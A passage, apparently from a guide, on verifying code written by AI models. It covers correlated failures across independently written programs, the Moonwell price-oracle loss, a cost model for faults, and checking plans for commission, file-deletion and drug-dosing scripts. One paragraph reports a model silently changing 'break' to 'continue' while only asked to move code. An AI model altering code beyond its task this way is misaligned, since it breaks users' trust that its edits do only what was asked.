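| All three miss | 30 | about 1 | about 31 |

The miss rates are the same as before, but 31 faults remain instead of 12. Adding another check as good as A would reduce the 31 to about 30. Suppose the author instead looks at some real results and finds half of the misstatements but nothing else. This check misses 85 of the 100 faults, so it would look like the worst of the four on its own. But it reduces the remaining faults to about 16. An author should therefore choose a further check by what the existing ones can't find, rather than by its overall success rate.

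### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978, several teams implement the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the result most programs return. If failures are independent, two of three programs will rarely be wrong at once.

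*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

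Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were errors in reasoning. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to calculate the angle at one of the points, which is either zero or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification, which had already been corrected during an earlier experiment. Most of the students had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several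 faults with others.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 23 models in five agent programs. The agents wrote 48 acceptable versions in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 27 of them never failed in a million tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 2.2.

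Voting still helped, because it removed mistakes that only one version in a group made. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. However, the groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, which suggests that nearly all of them contained the same mistake, shared by several versions, which voting could not remove.

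Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that 12 models, mostly older or smaller ones, wrote for 224 competition problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model. The programs were more likely to fail together on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. An author who wants a second opinion is therefore better off using a different model than rewording the prompt.

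It is less clear whether better models make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on benchmark questions, more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. The tasks and measures differ, so both results may be right.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a result is right, as is agreement between several programs written by one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These were multiple-choice questions, though, where models will sometimes agree by chance because there are only a few wrong answers, whereas a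 program can be wrong in many ways.

### Wrong logic that passed review

Several reviews can miss the same fault, as happened with a price error at Moonwell in February 2026. Moonwell lets people borrow cryptocurrency against deposits, and a component called a price oracle (unrelated to a test oracle) supplies the value of those deposits. Moonwell accepts deposits of cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the currency ether. The software must multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether to get the token's price in dollars. A new configuration left out this multiplication, according to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. The software therefore valued each token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Other users could then repay small debts and seize the borrowers' deposits, and they took 1,096 cbETH in all. About $1.78 million in loans remained unpaid.

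The cause of the loss is clear, but it is uncertain what part the model played. The change named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, leaves the faulty price calculation out of its list of Claude's edits but later blames the AI for the error. Moonwell had also suffered two other pricing failures in the months before. The case is therefore better evidence about checking changes than about the quality of generated code.

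Rekt reports that people and GitHub's Copilot reviewed the change and that 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's governance process were in favor. Apparently nobody compared the resulting price with the market price. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, who says that automated tests catch such errors whoever wrote the code, but that no test checked whether the price was plausible. A test that required every price to be within 10% of an exchange's price would have failed immediately.

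*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a smaller case in which the model's role is clear. While moving code from one file to another, the model changed the word "break" to "continue". "Break" ends a loop, while "continue" starts its next round, so the program repeated the same steps forever and crashed the system, which at least made the fault obvious. The change was a departure because moving code shouldn't alter it, and a tool that compares the old and new text would have found the change.

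A fault in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was harder to recognise. The company wanted the tool to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the tool instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made the model seem forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated reviews and tests. It isn't established that a model wrote it. InfoQ (2026) reports that in a later experiment with the same change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault when it could see enough of the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines may lack the information it needs to find such a fault.

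Outages at Amazon are a less suitable example. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that an internal document had initially named AI-assisted changes as a factor in several incidents. Amazon replied that none involved code written by AI, and that in one an engineer had followed an agent's inaccurate advice.

### What should raise the level of checking

An author can estimate what a fault would cost before deciding how hard to look for it. Let p be the probability that the code still contains a fault, h the damage it does per day, t the number of days until someone notices, and r the cost of putting things right. The expected loss is

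p × (h × t + r).

Suppose that p is 5%, a fault in the commission function costs 20 currency units a day, nobody notices for 200 days, and repairing the accounts costs 1,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × (4,000 + 1,000) = 250. A further check that finds half of the remaining faults saves 125 on average, so it is worth about two hours of work at 60 an hour. If monitoring would reveal the fault after 30 days, the expected loss falls to 80 and the same check saves only 40. These figures are invented. Authors can only guess at their own, but a rough guess can show whether ten minutes or two days of checking would be reasonable.

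| Question | Why it matters | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| How much damage can an error do? | It increases h or r | Work out more results by hand; limit how much the program can do at once |
| Can anyone undo the error? | If not, r may have no upper limit | Check before release; delay payments and deletions |
| How soon would someone notice? | Damage accumulates until then | Monitor results, because the people affected may have no way to tell |
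| How unusual is the logic? | It increases p | Test each unusual rule separately |
| How much of the code can the author read? | An author who can't read it will miss more departures | Rely more on results; ask a colleague to match the lines |

The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk. In Schneier's example, changing one word crashed the system. Unusual logic needs checking even when the rule is short, because a model may replace it with a more familiar version.

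### Three cases

Two comparisons are probably enough for a script that counts last year's orders by city for a presentation, because the author will see the result before anyone uses it and can repeat the count in a minute. The author can compare the sum of the city counts with the total number of orders, which would show if the script had dropped orders without a city, and compare the count for one small city with a count by hand.

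A script that runs only once can still do permanent damage. If it deletes duplicate photos, the author should first have it list the pairs it found and should open a few of them, since different photos may have the same name. The script can then move the files to another folder instead of deleting them, and the author can empty that folder a month later.

The commission function needs more work because it determines someone's pay and because neither the agent nor the shop is likely to notice an error of a few cents. But the amounts are modest, and the shop can correct them with the next payment. A reasonable plan is:

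1. Write the corrected pseudocode with its examples.
2. Work out about ten results by hand from real orders, including a partial refund and an order on the last day.
3. Run random tests of the rule that two half-months add up to the whole month.
4. Compare the function's results for last year's orders with the old spreadsheet.
5. Have a model from another company match the code to the pseudocode and report each difference with an input.

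This might take two or three hours. A formal proof would add little for such a short loop.

A medical calculation needs a different standard. Suppose the pseudocode for a clinic's dosing rule is "10 mg per unit of weight, at most 400 mg". A child who weighs 20 kilograms should get 200 mg, but the pseudocode doesn't specify the unit. A program that receives the weight as 44 pounds calculates 440 mg, then reduces it to 400 mg. The child gets twice the right dose, and the upper limit makes the result look acceptable.

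When a program calculates drug doses, someone besides its author should know what it ought to do. A pharmacist who hasn't seen the pseudocode or the code can work out the expected doses for several patients, including the lightest, the heaviest, and some with missing data. The program should reject implausible combinations of age and weight, and a clinician should confirm each dose. A second person should also check every line of the code against the pseudocode. For a payment system, the expected results should be payments instead of doses, and the author should add tests that interrupt the program halfway or start it twice.

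Even a very large number of passing tests can't establish that such software is safe. By the 3/p rule for random tests, an author would need about 3 billion passing tests, each checked against a dose known to be correct, to be 95% confident that fewer than one dose in a billion is wrong. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods can't measure reliability as high as life-critical software requires. They add that running several versions doesn't solve the problem, because experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The clinic therefore has to limit the harm a wrong dose can cause.

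### Safeguards after release

The old and new systems can run side by side for a while, with only the old one making payments. The shop can then compare the two commissions calculated for each order. Comparing only monthly totals could miss errors, because a commission that is a cent too high can cancel out another that is a cent too low. The trial should include at least one month-end.

A gradual rollout starts with a few agents and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but the first agents may not handle an order that triggers a fault. If a fault affects one order in 500 and the first agents handle 100 orders, there is an 82% chance that it affects none of them. The shop should therefore start with agents who handle many refunds and late orders, and check their results by hand.

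Monitoring works best with a figure that should hardly change. Suppose the shop has 100,000 orders averaging 40.00, and one order in 20 is partly refunded, with the shop keeping 60% of the order's value on average. The shop keeps 3.92 million in total, so the correct commission at 5% is 196,000. A function that skips partly refunded orders calculates 190,000. That 3% drop in commission could easily look like a slow month, but a change from 5% to 4.85% of the amount kept is easy to notice. The shop has to take the amount kept from its payment records, because a figure from the function itself could contain the same mistake.

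This monitor would not reveal the wrong tie rule. If the rule changes the fee by a cent on one order in 40, the total changes by about 25.00 in 196,000, so finding the error would require comparing individual orders.

Noticing a fault helps only if someone can stop it. According to Rekt, Moonwell's risk manager reacted within four minutes and stopped nearly all new borrowing of cbETH. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, during which users continued to seize deposits. Before releasing a change, an author should test both the change and the way to stop or reverse it.

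Some older safety systems stop automatically when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which disconnected if its two programs differed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red. Both had a safe state to fall back on. A shop also has one, because it can delay a payment by a day. A hospital may not be able to delay a dose, so it needs a person who can calculate it another way.

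### Whether checking costs more than writing the code

Writing a program directly might be faster than writing detailed pseudocode, working out test results and reviewing the model's code. This is often true of a function as short as the commission loop, whose pseudocode is about as long as its code. Reviewing may also take longer when a model wrote the code, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

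But people who write their own code also have to check it. Knight and Leveson's programmers recorded spending an average of 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 hours designing and writing the program, and 26.6 hours debugging and testing it. If a model had done all the designing and writing, it would have saved only about a third of the total. After the testing, the programs still contained 45 faults between them. The programmers were students in the 1980s working on an unusually intricate problem, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

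A fair comparison therefore leaves out checks the author would need either way. In the invented examples below, these are the tests with worked-out results.

| Program | Writing it by hand | Detailed pseudocode | Extra checks because a model wrote it | Time saved by using a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission loop | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | −15 minutes |
| Batch system for 100,000 orders | 16 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |

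Higher output at a company doesn't settle the question either, because part of the apparent saving may come from less checking. The developers whom He and colleagues followed merged more changes, but people reviewed a smaller share of them.

Models have made some checks much cheaper. The Shape of Code points out that writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost by about the number of versions, and a model can now produce them at little expense. Model reviews are cheap too. But these checks are also the most likely to repeat the original model's mistakes. Someone who knows the shop's rules still has to work out the right commission on a partly refunded order, though this takes only a minute for a single order.
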